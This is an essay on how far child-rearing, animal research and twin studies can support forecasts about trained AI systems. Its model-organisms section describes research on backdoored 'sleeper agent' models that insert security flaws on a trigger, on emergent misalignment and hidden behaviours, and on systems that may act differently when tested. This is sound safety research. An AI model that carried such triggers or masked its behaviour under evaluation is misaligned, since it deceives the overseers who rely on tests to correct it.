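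A test on human cells could have given a warning. *"Cytokine storm" in the phase I trial of monoclonal antibody TGN1412* describes laboratory procedures, developed after the trial, in which the antibody made human white blood cells release large amounts of the same kinds of protein as in the trial. The experimenters had to fix the antibody to a surface in particular ways to get this reaction, so simply adding it to human cells might have missed the danger too.

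### Suggesting a hypothesis and testing it

In *Two Models of Models in Biomedical Research*, LaFollette and Shanks (1995) argue that studying animals is a good way to come up with hypotheses about people but usually a poor way to test them. They call an animal a *hypothetical analogical model* when researchers use it to get ideas, and a *causal analogue model* when researchers use it to infer what will happen in people.

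One example is phenol, which the body makes easier to excrete by attaching another substance to it. Pigs process 95% of it with glucuronic acid, whereas people process only 12% this way, so a reasonable guess based on pigs would be far off. Rats process 45% with sulphate and people 80%, so a guess based on rats would be closer. Both guesses were worth testing, but only measurements in people could show which was better. All three species get rid of phenol, but this similarity in function doesn't extend to the mechanism.

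A causal analogue model has to meet a stricter standard. It needs the causal link that Hesse required, and there must also be no causally relevant difference between animal and human. Bartha, by contrast, tolerates differences that nobody has checked. LaFollette and Shanks also doubt that partial similarity is enough. Suppose two species share mechanisms $a$, $b$ and $c$, but one also has $d$ and $e$ while the other has $x$ and $y$. A response that depends on $a$, $b$ and $c$ will carry over only if these mechanisms work independently of the others, and in evolved organisms mechanisms usually interact.

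Their conclusion seems too sweeping. How much similarity an inference requires depends on what it predicts. Yeast has no blood cholesterol for statins to lower, but it has counterparts of the gene for the enzyme they block. Researchers have used yeast to study how statins affect cells, and some of the results matched experiments on human cells. But yeast would be useless for predicting heart attacks. Predictions about a whole organism require far more similarity, because more mechanisms can interfere.

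Developmental comparisons vary in the same way. "Rewarding a behaviour makes it more frequent" is a claim about one mechanism, and it could hold for both a dog and a network. "A learner that was treated well will be trustworthy" is a claim about how the whole system will behave in situations new to it. Most predictions people care about are of the second kind, and LaFollette and Shanks's objection is strongest against those.

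### How often animal results hold for people

A record of successes can be misleading. Defenders of animal testing have argued that all of the roughly thirty substances then known to cause cancer in people also cause it in rats, at high doses. LaFollette and Shanks reply that in one study, rats also developed cancer from 19 of 20 substances that probably don't cause it in people. If both figures are right, the ratio in Bayes' rule is

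$$\frac{P(\text{cancer in rats}\mid\text{causes cancer in people})}{P(\text{cancer in rats}\mid\text{does not})}=\frac{1}{0.95}\approx 1.05,$$

and a positive result in rats hardly changes the odds. Likewise, a comparison that would predict disaster for any AI system, however developers trained it, can't help anyone tell a dangerous system from a safe one.

Other tests of toxicity do better, and their results are evidence about effects in people, though far from a reliable forecast. *Six decades of evidence* (Filipova, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry analysis in which 48% of the toxic effects seen in people had also appeared in animals. When an effect was absent in people, it was also absent in animals 84% of the time. So animals were three times as likely to show an effect if it occurred in people as if it didn't. *A large-scale concordance study of toxicity findings across preclinical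 species and humans* (Liu and Fan, 2026) reports that the analysis covered 182 drugs. Effects occurred in people about 20% of the time overall, 43% of the time when animals had shown them, and 14% of the time when animals hadn't.

In their own study of 7,565 drugs, Liu and Fan found that the value of animal results varies greatly with the species and the type of harm. For conventional, small-molecule drugs, psychiatric effects made up 5.4% of reported side effects in people but less than 1% in animals. Animals may have such effects less often, or experimenters may be unable to recognise them. Either way, the animal records contain the least evidence about changes in mood and thought, which are closest to what people want to predict about AI.

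*Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) collected 122 reviews and followed the 281 treatments whose first animal study was more than ten years old. Half of these had reached a human study, 40% had reached a randomised trial, and regulators had approved 5%.

The 5% does not measure how often results in animals differ from results in people. A treatment may never reach regulators because its maker ran out of money or couldn't manufacture it, as Sueur (2026) acknowledges in *The 5% Problem*. Sueur, who advocates methods without animals, describes the figure as the share of treatments approved after succeeding in animals, but Ineichen and colleagues counted treatments that had been tested in animals, whatever the result. Their sample came from reviews of translation from animals to people, which may be more common in fields that have already had some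 success, so the figure may be too high. Companies also usually abandon a drug that fails in animals, as nearly happened with compactin, so nobody learns whether it would have worked in people.

Ineichen and colleagues also report 86% "concordance" between animal and human studies. This figure is the ratio between the shares of positive results in the two groups, not the share of cases in which they agreed. For the 62 treatments in this part of the analysis, 79% of animal studies were positive, as were 62% of clinical studies and 50% of randomised trials. If half the studies in each group were positive purely by chance, the ratio would be 100%, even though the animal results would give no information about which treatments work.

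A narrower and stricter count gives a similarly low number. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,257 studies of treatments for acute injuries in rodents and rabbits. Of the 83 drugs that had gone on to human trials and had clear outcomes, 3 (3.6%) became the first of their kind to win approval for the injury tested in animals. Another 29 won approval for something else. The 3.6% is not comparable with Ineichen's 5%, because all 83 drugs had already reached human trials. Poor experiments account for some of the failures. Only 18% of the animal studies clearly used an adequate method of randomisation. The species difference is therefore only part of the explanation, and low approval rates don't measure it.

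Animal research has no single success rate that could be applied to AI. *Animal to human translation*, a review of 121 earlier publications, found reported rates from 0% to 100%, and Filipova and colleagues note that it could not identify what made translation succeed. Medical research also has an advantage that comparisons between child development and AI training lack, because rats and people share ancestors, organs and most of their biochemistry. This is a reason to start with less confidence in inferences from children to neural networks, unless someone has compared the relevant steps.

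### Model organisms in AI research

AI researchers can study something closer to the AI systems they want to understand than any child or animal. They train a model, often a small one, to have a particular fault, then study how the fault arises and whether they can detect or remove it. They call such a model a *model organism*, though it is more like a mouse that scientists have given a disease than like the standard species of general biology.

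In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. They then applied the usual safety training, which failed to remove the behaviour. Because they trained the fault in deliberately, the experiment does not show how likely such a fault is to develop unintentionally.

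A model organism is useful as a source partly because researchers can inspect its internal activity, copy it and retrain it as often as their budget allows. It also usually has the same basic design as the target, learns from similar text and changes through the same gradient descent, so many of the steps at which a child might differ from a model are the same by construction. The main remaining differences are the model organism's size and how it acquired the fault.

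Medical researchers distinguish between three kinds of validity, which Green describes as follows. A model has *face validity* if its symptoms resemble those of the condition it represents, *construct validity* if the underlying causes match, and *predictive validity* if it forecasts outcomes correctly. A network that researchers have trained to deceive has face validity almost by definition. Its construct validity is less certain, because a network that deceives in ordinary use would have become deceptive in some other way. Epilepsy researchers face a similar choice between rats that develop seizures spontaneously and rats in which they induce seizures. Induced seizures are less like the human disease, but they make it easier to isolate causes.

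The evidence on model size is partly encouraging. In *Sleeper Agents*, the hidden behaviour survived safety training best in the largest models, so tests on small models underestimated that problem, much as tests on rats probably underestimate the effect of aflatoxin. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues showed that training on a narrow set of bad advice can make a model behave badly in general. They produced the effect in three families of models, ranging from half a billion to 32 billion weights. This is robustness analysis applied to AI, although all of the models were language models of broadly similar design.

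How a model acquires its fault may matter more than its size. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on a narrow topic leaves marks in a network's internal activity even when it is reading unrelated text. Investigators can use these marks to work out what the training was about. Mixing ordinary text into the training data largely removed the marks. A detection method that succeeds on a typical model organism might therefore be detecting a by-product of how researchers made the model. Minder and colleagues warn that such models may be unrealistic stand-ins for models with broader training.

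*AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, suggests the same conclusion. They used several training methods to give 56 models hidden behaviours, then tested tools for uncovering them. The tools' success depended heavily on the training method, and behaviours learned from synthetic documents were easier to find than those learned from demonstrations.

None of these experiments rules out masking in larger models. A more capable system might detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which a small model organism may be unable to do. As with TGN1412, a close match in the mechanism under study would then give false reassurance. Researchers can look for this problem by producing the same fault in several ways, in models of several sizes, and checking whether the results change with capability.

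## What upbringing does and what the learner supplies

Parents who have raised a kind child usually think their parenting helped. The same parenting would not make a lizard kind, so the result must also depend on the child. Comparisons between child-rearing and AI training depend on how much the child contributes, because a developer can copy what parents do without having a learner that resembles a child.

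### The detached lever

Yudkowsky made this point in 2008 and called the mistake the *detached lever fallacy*. The name comes from a television episode that he had only heard about, in which the heroes capture an alien ship that can pass through asteroids. They pry a lever off its bridge and fit it to their own ship, which can then pass through asteroids too. In reality the lever would do nothing, because the machinery it controlled would still be on the alien ship.

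He thought people understandably give upbringing too much credit because they notice what varies. Homes differ visibly, while the inherited machinery that responds to a home is hidden in the brain and is much the same in every child. So when children from kind homes grow up kind, people credit the homes. They then expect a kind home to do as much for an AI, which doesn't have that machinery unless somebody has supplied it.

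His main example is an animal that grows a thicker coat in cold weather. The cold seems to produce the coat, yet this animal needs more inherited machinery than one that is furry all year, because it must also sense the cold and connect that sense to the fur. A species without this equipment just gets cold. Yudkowsky thought that returning kindness for kindness was a conditional response of the same sort, built by natural selection because it pays off in repeated dealings. He added that children don't simply copy their surroundings. Those who hear only a makeshift mixture of languages turn it into a language with a proper grammar, and Soviet indoctrination failed to produce selfless citizens. (The Soviet example is weaker, since the adults in charge were not selfless either and the children could copy them.)

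He concluded that nobody could make an AI kind by giving it loving but occasionally strict parents. Programmers could more easily make an AI kind outright than make one that becomes kind when people treat it well. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would keep that goal even if people raised it kindly.

### Chimpanzees raised as children

If Yudkowsky is right about the hidden machinery, different learners should learn different things in the same home. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in Gua, a chimpanzee aged seven and a half months. They raised her for nine months beside their son Donald, who was about ten weeks older, and never caged her or treated her as a pet. In *The Ape and the Child*, Kellogg (1933) counted the spoken words and phrases to which Gua and Donald had each learned a distinct response.

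| End of month | Gua | Donald |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 2 |
| 4 | 14 | 8 |
| 5 | 21 | 20 |
| 6 | 28 | 32 |
| 9 | 58 | 68 |

Chimpanzees mature faster than humans, so Gua's early lead doesn't mean that she was better at language. She could obey "Get up on the chair" at an age when Donald couldn't climb. The totals overstate how many separate words either of them knew. When the Kelloggs made up names for a hose, a chain and a belt, neither Gua nor Donald did much better than chance, even after nearly 100 trials with each object.

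The chimpanzee Gua never spoke. The Kelloggs said "papa" to her for months and moved her lips in time with the word, but she never tried to make the sound. She also didn't babble, as babies do for months before their first word.

To separate heredity from rearing, the Kelloggs asked whether Gua could have developed each behaviour outside a human home. They credited the home with her eating with a spoon, opening doors and offering a kiss to be forgiven, all of which she did better or more often than Donald. They attributed her weaker imitation and her habit of biting to heredity. According to the summary in Time's *Babe & Ape* (1933), Gua behaved like a child except when the structure of her body and brain prevented it. Almost any result would fit that summary, because it attributes every failure to heredity without separate evidence.

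The Kelloggs were more careful and expected others to dispute some of their sorting. They wished they had taken Gua in younger and kept her longer. They would also have preferred a family with older children, who would have been less likely to imitate the ape. Donald had learned to answer "Do you want orange?" by imitating Gua's food bark, and he gave the bark more reliably than she did.

Keith and Catherine Hayes addressed the first two of these objections. They took in a chimpanzee called Viki a few days after her birth and kept her for six years. They began speech training when she was five months old, and Mississippi State University's *Viki Says "Mama"* reports that she needed another five months to produce even the crudest sounds consistently. The Hayeses shaped her lips by hand and rewarded each closer attempt. *How Animals Communicate* reports that her final vocabulary was four words,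 "mama", "papa", "cup" and "up", which she said hoarsely and often used for the wrong things.

Viki's upbringing seems to have made much more difference to her use of tools. In one puzzle, the solver had to hit a string with a stick to open a box of fruit. According to Mississippi State University's *Viki Solves Stick and Tunnel Problem*, Viki solved it after one demonstration and children after one to four, while a chimpanzee raised in a laboratory had made no progress after six. The university also reports that in a second puzzle Viki needed two demonstrations and the four children needed one or two, while the laboratory chimpanzee had made no progress after 11 trials. This compares animals of the same species raised differently, but only one chimpanzee was raised each way.

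The reason Viki hardly spoke is less clear than it once seemed. *Transition to language* (2022) rejects as out of date the once-popular explanation that apes have the wrong vocal tract for speech. In *Chimpanzee utterances refute purported missing links for novel vocalizations and syllabic speech* (2024), Ekström, Gannon and colleagues analysed old footage of two other chimpanzees who had lived among people. Both could say something close to "mama". Ekström and colleagues told 61 listeners that they were hearing people with speech disorders, and the listeners reported "m" more often than any other consonant.

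Viki may have been able to control her voice but had little inclination to play with it. She copied her foster parents when they dusted, washed dishes and sharpened pencils, but not when they talked. In 1966 two other psychologists, Allen and Beatrix Gardner, began teaching American Sign Language to a chimpanzee called Washoe and got much further, though whether she learned a language remained in dispute. These cases suggest that a learner may have much of the machinery but not respond to its teachers' method, a possibility that Yudkowsky's story leaves out because it treats the machinery as either present or absent.

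### Wolf pups and dog puppies

A single ape may be unusual for her species. Wolves and dogs allow a better test, because researchers can raise dozens of each.

Salomons and colleagues (2021) compared 44 dog puppies with 37 wolf pups, all between 5 and 18 weeks old. They deliberately gave the wolves more human company, feeding them by hand and sleeping beside them from soon after birth, while most of the dogs still lived with their mothers and littermates. In one test, a person hid food in one of two bowls and indicated the right one, for example by pointing. Of 31 dog puppies, 17 chose correctly with some consistency, while none of 26 wolf pups did better than guessing. The wolves did about as well as the dogs on tests of memory and self-control, so they weren't simply slower to develop.

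The dog puppies were also 30 times as likely to approach a stranger, which makes the pointing result harder to interpret. A wolf pup may fail because it can't read the gesture or because it would rather keep away from the person making it. *Explaining Dog Wolf Differences in Utilizing Human Pointing Gestures* (2009) found no difference in success at eight weeks with simpler pointing, although the wolves struggled and bit more while a handler held them. Many wolf pups were too hard to test, so this comparison may have included only the calmest. The dogs did much better than the wolves at four months, when the gesture was brief and made from farther away.

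Similar doubts apply to other tests. Dogs look at people more than wolves do, even when both are raised the same way. But *Evidence for the communicative function of human-directed gazing* (2024) notes that when the test uses a box that nobody can open, wolves may look up less because they keep working at the box for longer. Range and Virányi, who raise both species identically, suggest in *Tracking the evolutionary origins of dog-human cooperation* (2015) that dogs may only be readier to accept people as partners, not more tolerant or cooperative in general. *Wolves lead and dogs follow, but they both cooperate with humans* (2019) reports that wolves can work with people too.

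These explanations disagree about what dogs inherit, but in all of them something inherited changes what a young animal gets from human company, and extra company didn't make up for this difference in the wolves. Dogs and wolves are close relatives, so the difference between learners doesn't have to be large to matter. Trainers meet a related limit when instinct interferes with behaviour they have taught.

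### Twins and adopted children

Human children differ from one another far less than Gua differed from Donald, but researchers can study them by the thousand. Twin studies compare identical twins, who share essentially all their genes, with fraternal twins, who on average share half of the genes that vary between people. The simplest model divides the variation in a trait into a part due to genes ($a^2$), a part due to whatever makes children in the same home alike ($c^2$), and a remainder that includes measurement error ($e^2$). The correlations between twins are then

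$$r_{\text{identical}}=a^2+c^2,\qquad r_{\text{fraternal}}=\tfrac12a^2+c^2,$$

so that $c^2=2r_{\text{fraternal}}-r_{\text{identical}}$. If identical twins correlate at 0.60 and fraternal twins at 0.35, the shared home accounts for 10% of the variation, genes for 50%, and everything else for 40%. The method assumes that parents and others don't treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect the trait.

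Polderman and colleagues (2015) combined fifty years of twin studies, covering more than 17,000 traits, and found that on average genes accounted for 49% of the variation and the shared environment for 17%. The shared environment may account for even less of the variation in kindness. Knafo and Plomin (2006) had parents of 9,424 pairs of twins rate how considerate and helpful their children were. The shared environment accounted for 47% of the variation at age two but only 3% at age seven, while the genetic share rose from 32% to 61%. Teachers' ratings at age seven gave broadly similar results.

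Another method is to study identical twins who grew up apart. Bouchard and colleagues (1990) found that these twins were about as alike in personality as identical twins who grew up together. Kellogg had already pointed out in 1933 that such twins may have shared a home before they were separated, which weakens the comparison.

Adoption separates the parents who supply the genes from the parents who supply the home. Mednick and colleagues (1984) looked up criminal convictions among Danish adoptees and both sets of parents. Among adopted sons, 13.5% had a conviction when no parent did, 14.7% when only an adoptive parent did, 20.0% when only a biological parent did, and 24.5% when both an adoptive and a biological parent did. Having a convicted adoptive parent was therefore associated with an increase of about one percentage point among sons without a convicted biological parent and over four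 points among sons with one. The last group contained only 143 men, so the difference between these increases is uncertain, but it is what one would expect if some children are more sensitive to their upbringing than others.

These results weaken the premise of the argument from warm parents to warm training, because they make a shared inherited temperament a likelier reason why warm parents have kind children. But a small $c^2$ means only that *differences* between the homes in the study explain little of the difference between the children, and upbringing may still have a large effect. If every family in a study speaks English at home, the home explains none of the variation in whether the children speak English, although they would all have spoken Korean had they grown up in Korean families. A study of ordinary families can't detect the effect of something that they all do. $c^2$ also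 excludes parenting effects that differ between siblings, so if strictness calms one sibling and angers another, the effect goes into $e^2$.

The estimates also depend on which homes researchers study. Adoption agencies screen parents, so the worst homes are missing from adoption studies. Turkheimer and colleagues (2003) found that among seven-year-old American twins from poor families, the shared environment explained about 60% of the variation in IQ and genes almost none, while in well-off families the result was nearly the reverse. Studies in Europe have generally not found this pattern. Upbringing can also raise an average without explaining much of the variation around it. Kendler and colleagues (2015) compared 436 pairs of Swedish brothers in which one was raised by his biological parents and the other was adopted, usually into a better-educated home. The adopted brothers scored 4.4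 IQ points higher on average.

These percentages don't transfer to AI. Developers can choose between training sets that differ far more than the homes in any twin study, and they can start two training runs from identical weights. The learners are then identical, so $a^2$ is zero, and any difference in outcome comes from the training or from chance. Citing twin studies to show that training data can't shape a model's character is as large a leap as expecting kind data to work because kind parenting does.

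### "Don't steal" or "don't get caught"

When a parent punishes a child for stealing, the child could learn not to steal, or only not to get caught. Most children seem to learn, at least partly, not to steal. In a 2022 exchange about AI with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander asked whether this is because evolution prepares children to treat a punishment as a moral rule, and whether AI developers could copy whatever does this.

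Yudkowsky repeated the fur coat example and added that children inherit something like a list of parts rather than morality itself. In his view, the right experiences assemble some of these parts into a conscience. One part may be empathy. People predict what others will do by imagining themselves in their place, and a small addition to that machinery makes them feel some of what they imagine, so they wince when someone else's foot is hit by a rock that person dropped.

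Alexander suggested an explanation that requires no specialized mechanism. A five-year-old tries both "never steal" and "steal when you won't get caught", but five-year-olds are bad at stealing and get caught even when they think they won't. The child therefore settles on "never steal" and doesn't reconsider once stealing becomes easier. If so, a model that developers catch every time it misbehaves early in training might learn the same rule. Yudkowsky replied with the Soviet failure and an experiment in which people solve a logic puzzle more easily when it involves spotting a cheat, which he took as a sign of an inherited cheat detector. Even if he is right about the detector, it helps people catch others and does little to explain why a child would stop wanting to steal. His reply therefore doesn't refute Alexander's explanation, though Alexander had no evidence for it either.

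Yudkowsky also estimated how much evolution could have built into the brain. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes. If 90% of it does nothing and a tenth of the rest is for wiring the brain, about 7.5 megabytes are left to set up some 100 trillion connections. He used this to explain why inherited instincts are simple additions to older machinery. But 7.5 megabytes is also too little to specify a person's values item by item, so a great deal is left to learning.

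Alexander asked whether engineers could give a network the brain's structure and a child's experiences and get the same result. Yudkowsky replied that a child's experiences aren't in a form suited to gradient descent. Alexander then realized that he had been conflating evolution with childhood, although a single method does the work of both only in a network. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that nothing developers do with gradient descent would produce a system that learns "don't steal" as a person does. The fur coat example gives a reason not to expect the human result, but it doesn't show that the result won't happen. Showing that would require knowing what a network does learn from punishment.

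### People as evidence about how values form

In 2022, the alignment researcher Alex Turner drew a more hopeful lesson from human beings, using a way of thinking he had learned from Quintin Pope. Alignment researchers had long asked how to make an AI care about real diamonds rather than readings on its sensors, and some had looked for the answer in abstract mathematical agents. Turner pointed out that some people already care about diamonds, so a process that produces this value must exist, which can't be said of the mathematical proposals. He thought that evolution supplied crude rewards and a way of learning, and that particular values then formed within a lifetime.

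This doesn't revive the argument about kindly parents, because Turner explicitly declined to reason that alignment works in people and so should work in slightly more capable machines. He wanted to know the mechanism, including any special biases that people have and networks lack. In Bartha's terms, he was asking for the prior association, here the link between people's experiences and their values, before anyone uses it to make predictions about machines.

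Others replied that researchers had already considered how people come to treat one another well, and had found mechanisms that were unlikely to carry over to AI. For instance, people mostly live among others of similar power, and often treat weaker animals badly. Turner's defenders answered that parents love helpless children and that some people care deeply about animals. But parental love is a poor counterexample because it is one of the human responses most likely to have an inherited basis.

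They also argued from how much people differ. Choosing the best-behaved person out of a thousand takes only about ten bits of selection ($\log_2 1000\approx 10$), so whatever makes people good might be pushed much further. The twin studies complicate this argument, since much of the variation seems to come from the learners rather than from how they were raised. AI developers control both the learner and its training, but they would have to know which features of the learner to change.

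People also disagree about whether parents succeed because they understand their children. One view is that parents know their children's *inductive biases* well, meaning their tendencies to draw one general lesson rather than another from the same experience. For example, a father who sees his son scowl while agreeing to tidy his room can tell that the boy will stop tidying when the rewards stop. Critics answered that most values pass to children without anyone planning it, through shared genes and imitation of adults who aren't paying attention. One critic guessed that parents paid to make their children love the piano might succeed 35% of the time, against a base rate of 3%, so deliberate effort would help but explain little of why children end up like their parents.

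The small shared-environment estimates partly support the critics, because they suggest that differences in parents' skill have little effect. But if nearly all parents can read a scowl, comparing families would not reveal how much that ability matters. Developers can't assume they have a similar ability with neural networks, because nobody has grown up among them or been one.

### From written programs to trained networks

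In a 2008 reply to Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson granted that treating a program like a child would not be enough, but asked whether they could agree that a grown AI would still depend on the environment in which it was raised. Yudkowsky agreed, but said it would depend on the environment in whatever way its programmers had made it depend.

That condition dates from when he pictured people writing an AI's responses by hand. He asked whether programmers would really write, line by line, code that made an AI resent its low status and plot rebellion. Nobody has to write such code for a neural network. The models in *Sleeper Agents* learned from examples when to insert security flaws. Models can also pick up human reactions, including resentment, from the text they train on.

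Two other parts of the 2008 argument fail for the same reason. Unconditional kindness may be easier to write as code than kindness that depends on how the AI is treated, but developers can't write either into a network and have to train for both. The paperclip machine has a fixed goal before its childhood begins. A network starts pretraining with random weights and no goal to protect, and training changes the same weights that would have to store a goal. The example fits post-training better, since by then a model might have acquired aims that a little kindness wouldn't remove.

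Yudkowsky's central point, which holds no matter who writes the code, is that a good upbringing works on a particular learner, so we can't tell from its success with children what it would do for a different one. In an AI, the learner consists of the network's design, its training method and, by the time post-training starts, everything that pretraining has left in the weights. Two models could therefore learn different things from the same warm conversations, as Gua and Donald did from the same home.

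Developers can test this with far more subjects than the Kelloggs had. They could fine-tune a dozen differently pretrained models on identical conversations and compare how they behave in situations the conversations didn't cover. If the models behaved much alike, a forecaster could worry less about differences between language models, though all of them would still differ from a child. If they behaved very differently, forecasters couldn't predict a model's behavior from the conversations alone.

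## Six questions for judging a developmental comparison

Philosophers of analogy and biologists who extrapolate between species look for much the same things, and six questions cover most of them.

1. Is the finding about the child, animal or bred population secure, and is it causal?
2. Do we know what causes it?
3. Does that cause have a counterpart in AI training, and has anyone checked this at an intermediate step?
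4. Is there a critical difference, including any extra mechanism in the AI system that could hide or reverse the effect?
5. Was the prediction specific, did someone make it before the result came in, and was it unlikely without the analogy?
6. Do sources that are unlike one another agree?

### Whether the cause carries over

Findings about child-rearing can be much weaker than they sound. In the late 1940s, researchers tested the Freudian idea that gentle nursing, weaning and toilet training improve a child's personality. Children who were weaned gradually were more likely to have "high social standards", and late bladder training was associated with less nail biting. But *Hunting and Snooping* (Mayo 1996) reports that the researchers had run 460 significance tests. Only 18 results were significant at the 5% level, and 11 of those were in the direction the theory predicted. If none of these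 practices had any effect, chance alone would produce about 23 significant results. Anyone who used these findings to argue for introducing a model gradually to difficult data would be relying on correlations that chance could explain.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on analogy gives an example that shows why the cause matters. Suppose a used car's value to a particular buyer depends only on its year, make, mileage, condition, colour and accident history. Two cars that match on all of these must then have the same value to that buyer, so we can deduce one car's value from the other's. Nobody has such a list for what makes a child honest. Knowing the cause is the next best thing, because we then know which features have to match. For instance, each rival explanation of why warm parents have kind children would need a different counterpart in a model.

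A similar start and a similar result don't show that the cause is the same, as the phenol measurements in pigs, rats and people illustrate. The third question is therefore about an intermediate step.

The question about critical differences has to cover mechanisms that only the target has, such as the human immune-cell response that made TGN1412 dangerous. The question is also easy to abuse, because any two things differ and someone who dislikes a comparison can always reply that AI is different. That objection is relevant only if they identify which link in the comparison the difference breaks. A forecaster who assumes that a sufficiently intelligent system will get around every obstacle can dismiss any precedent this way, and then no observation of existing systems could count against the forecast.

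The last question asks for unlike sources because a dog and a child might agree only because both have brains.

### How much a comparison adds

The answers combine into a rough estimate of how far a comparison should move a forecast. Let $O$ be the predicted outcome, $b$ its base rate, and $M$ the claim that the source's cause operates in the target and nothing blocks it. If $M$ is true, the outcome has probability $P(O\mid M)$. If $M$ is false, the analogy gives no guidance and the forecaster falls back on $b$. So

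$$P(O)=P(M)\,P(O\mid M)+(1-P(M))\,b,$$

and subtracting $b$ leaves what the analogy adds:

$$P(O)-b=P(M)\,\bigl(P(O\mid M)-b\bigr).$$

Take the prediction that a model fine-tuned on considerate conversations will be considerate in situations unlike any in its training, because children become considerate by copying. The following figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Suppose there is a 0.9 probability that copying really does have this effect in children. If it does, there is a 0.7 probability that fine-tuning has a counterpart that picks up the same pattern. If both are true, there is a 0.8 probability that nothing else in the model's training undoes the effect. Then

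$$P(M)=0.9\times0.7\times0.8\approx0.5.$$

We can multiply the figures because each is conditional on the ones before it. We set $P(O\mid M)$ at 0.8 because a cause can operate and still be too weak to produce $O$. With a base rate of 0.3, the forecast rises to about 0.55.

| Illustrative case | $P(M)$ | Probability if the cause operates | Base rate | Forecast | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause probably carries over | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
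| Outcome likely anyway | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.775 | 0.025 |
| Cause probably doesn't carry over | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

The middle case would apply if ordinary post-training already made most models considerate. The comparison with children might then be sound but nearly useless for forecasting. The last case would apply if children's kindness depended mainly on attachment to the people who feed and protect them. When $P(O\mid M)$ is lower than the base rate, the gain is negative, and a sound analogy makes the outcome less likely.

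These results are less precise than they look. Someone more doubtful might put the three factors at 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6, which gives a forecast of about 0.4, while someone more confident might choose 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9, which gives nearly 0.7. The calculation is mainly useful for showing two people which factor they disagree about, so they can look for evidence on it.

Strictly, the fallback $b$ in the formula should be the probability of the outcome if $M$ is false. A forecaster who set the base rate at 0.3 partly because models copy people would count that reason twice by adding the analogy. If $M$ is false because reward training teaches the model to fake consideration, the probability of the outcome is lower than the base rate.

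Even very weak support counts as evidence, so a comparison can be evidence and still add almost nothing. *What is so special about analogue simulations?* (2022) attributes such support partly to an assumption that the source and the target are alike in the relevant respect. The formula includes most of that assumption in $P(M)$, to which a forecaster has to assign a number.

The gains from comparisons with several animals can't be added together. Adding three gains of 0.25 to a base rate of 0.3 would give an impossible probability of 1.05. If the animals agree because they share one cause, their agreement makes it more likely that the cause is general, which raises $P(M)$, but the forecast still can't exceed $P(O\mid M)$.

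### Choosing the analogy after the result

People who compare AI to something familiar have many analogies to choose from. *AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas's literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, covers 55, according to Making Science Public's *AI metaphor studies* (2025). Child-rearing and animal behaviour alone would supply many more, because there are several findings to draw on for each child and each species.

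With so many candidates, some comparison will fit almost any result. Suppose that 20 comparisons each have a 10% chance of matching an experiment's outcome by luck, independently of one another. The chance that at least one matches is

$$1-0.9^{20}\approx0.88.$$

When experiments showed that training on narrow bad advice makes models behave badly in general, it was easy to compare the models to a child who gets away with small thefts and moves on to larger ones. If the bad behaviour had stayed confined to the training topic, someone could have compared them to children who swear with their friends but not in front of their grandparents. Readers see only the comparison that fits what happened, much as readers of the infant-training study might have seen only its 11 favourable results.

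Philosophers disagree about whether making a prediction beforehand matters in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a thought experiment by Patrick Maher. One person predicts 100 coin tosses and gets the first 99 right. Another watches those 99 tosses and then predicts the last. Both predict heads for the 100th toss. We trust the first person more, because 99 correct predictions are strong evidence of a reliable method.

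John Maynard Keynes thought that making a prediction before seeing the evidence adds no support to a hypothesis. In his view, the support comes from whatever other reason people had for proposing the hypothesis in advance, and they usually have one. Marc Lange changed the coin example so that the first 99 tosses alternate between tails and heads. In this version, the person who only watched seems about as trustworthy as the one who predicted, because both can easily see the pattern.

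Lange's version suggests that if only one comparison were available and its mechanism were well understood, it would matter little whether someone thought of it before or after the experiment. Developmental comparisons are closer to Maher's original case, because people can choose among many sources and describe each in many ways. An advance prediction shows that the result didn't guide the choice.

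The prediction also has to be specific enough to fail. Mayo calls a test *severe* if a false hypothesis would probably fail it. The prediction "Early experience will leave a mark on the model" would pass nearly any test, since all training changes the weights. "Values trained early will take more fine-tuning to remove than the same values trained late" could easily turn out false, so it would be stronger evidence for the comparison if it came true.

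A comparison chosen after the result is known can still gain support by correctly predicting something new. Anthropic compared its experiment on cheating to playing a bully in a school play only after running it, but the comparison suggests that explicit permission should also work for other kinds of misconduct. This should happen only if the model treats permission as making the act a performance, and not if it merely learns that people tolerate misconduct. Writing this prediction down before running the next experiment prevents a forecaster from picking whichever of 20 comparisons best fits the result.

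### Barnett's objection to AI risk analogies

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett made a broader objection in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* (2024). He accepted that analogies can help explain an idea, but thought people often mistake them for arguments. A vivid comparison can give the impression that the speaker has a specific, credible model of how AI will behave when no such model exists. One of his examples was the comparison of AI to an alien species, which suggests a stranger with unknown aims and leaves out that developers train AI on human writing and decide what to reward.

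The objection also applies to reassuring comparisons. "AI is like a child we raise" lets the speaker suggest affection and gradual maturity without saying what would produce them. Comparing AI to Hinton's tiger cub or to a friendly family dog implies a prediction, which a listener can accept without noticing that nobody has argued for it.

One reply is that analogies are weak evidence, and that we should discard them only when we have something better, such as a model or a reference class. A *model* here is an explicit account of how the outcome comes about, for example which behaviour earns reward and what the network learns from it. A *reference class* is a group of similar past cases in which we can count how often the outcome occurred. Either should normally outweigh an analogy. They can also supply the numbers an analogy needs, with $b$ coming from a reference class and $P(M)$ and $P(O\mid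 M)$ from a model.

Choosing a reference class, like drawing an analogy, requires a judgement about which resemblances matter. A future AI system could be grouped with new technologies, introduced species or newly hired employees, and these groups have very different track records. Previous AI systems are a better reference class, but forecasters often want to know about a system that differs from all of them.

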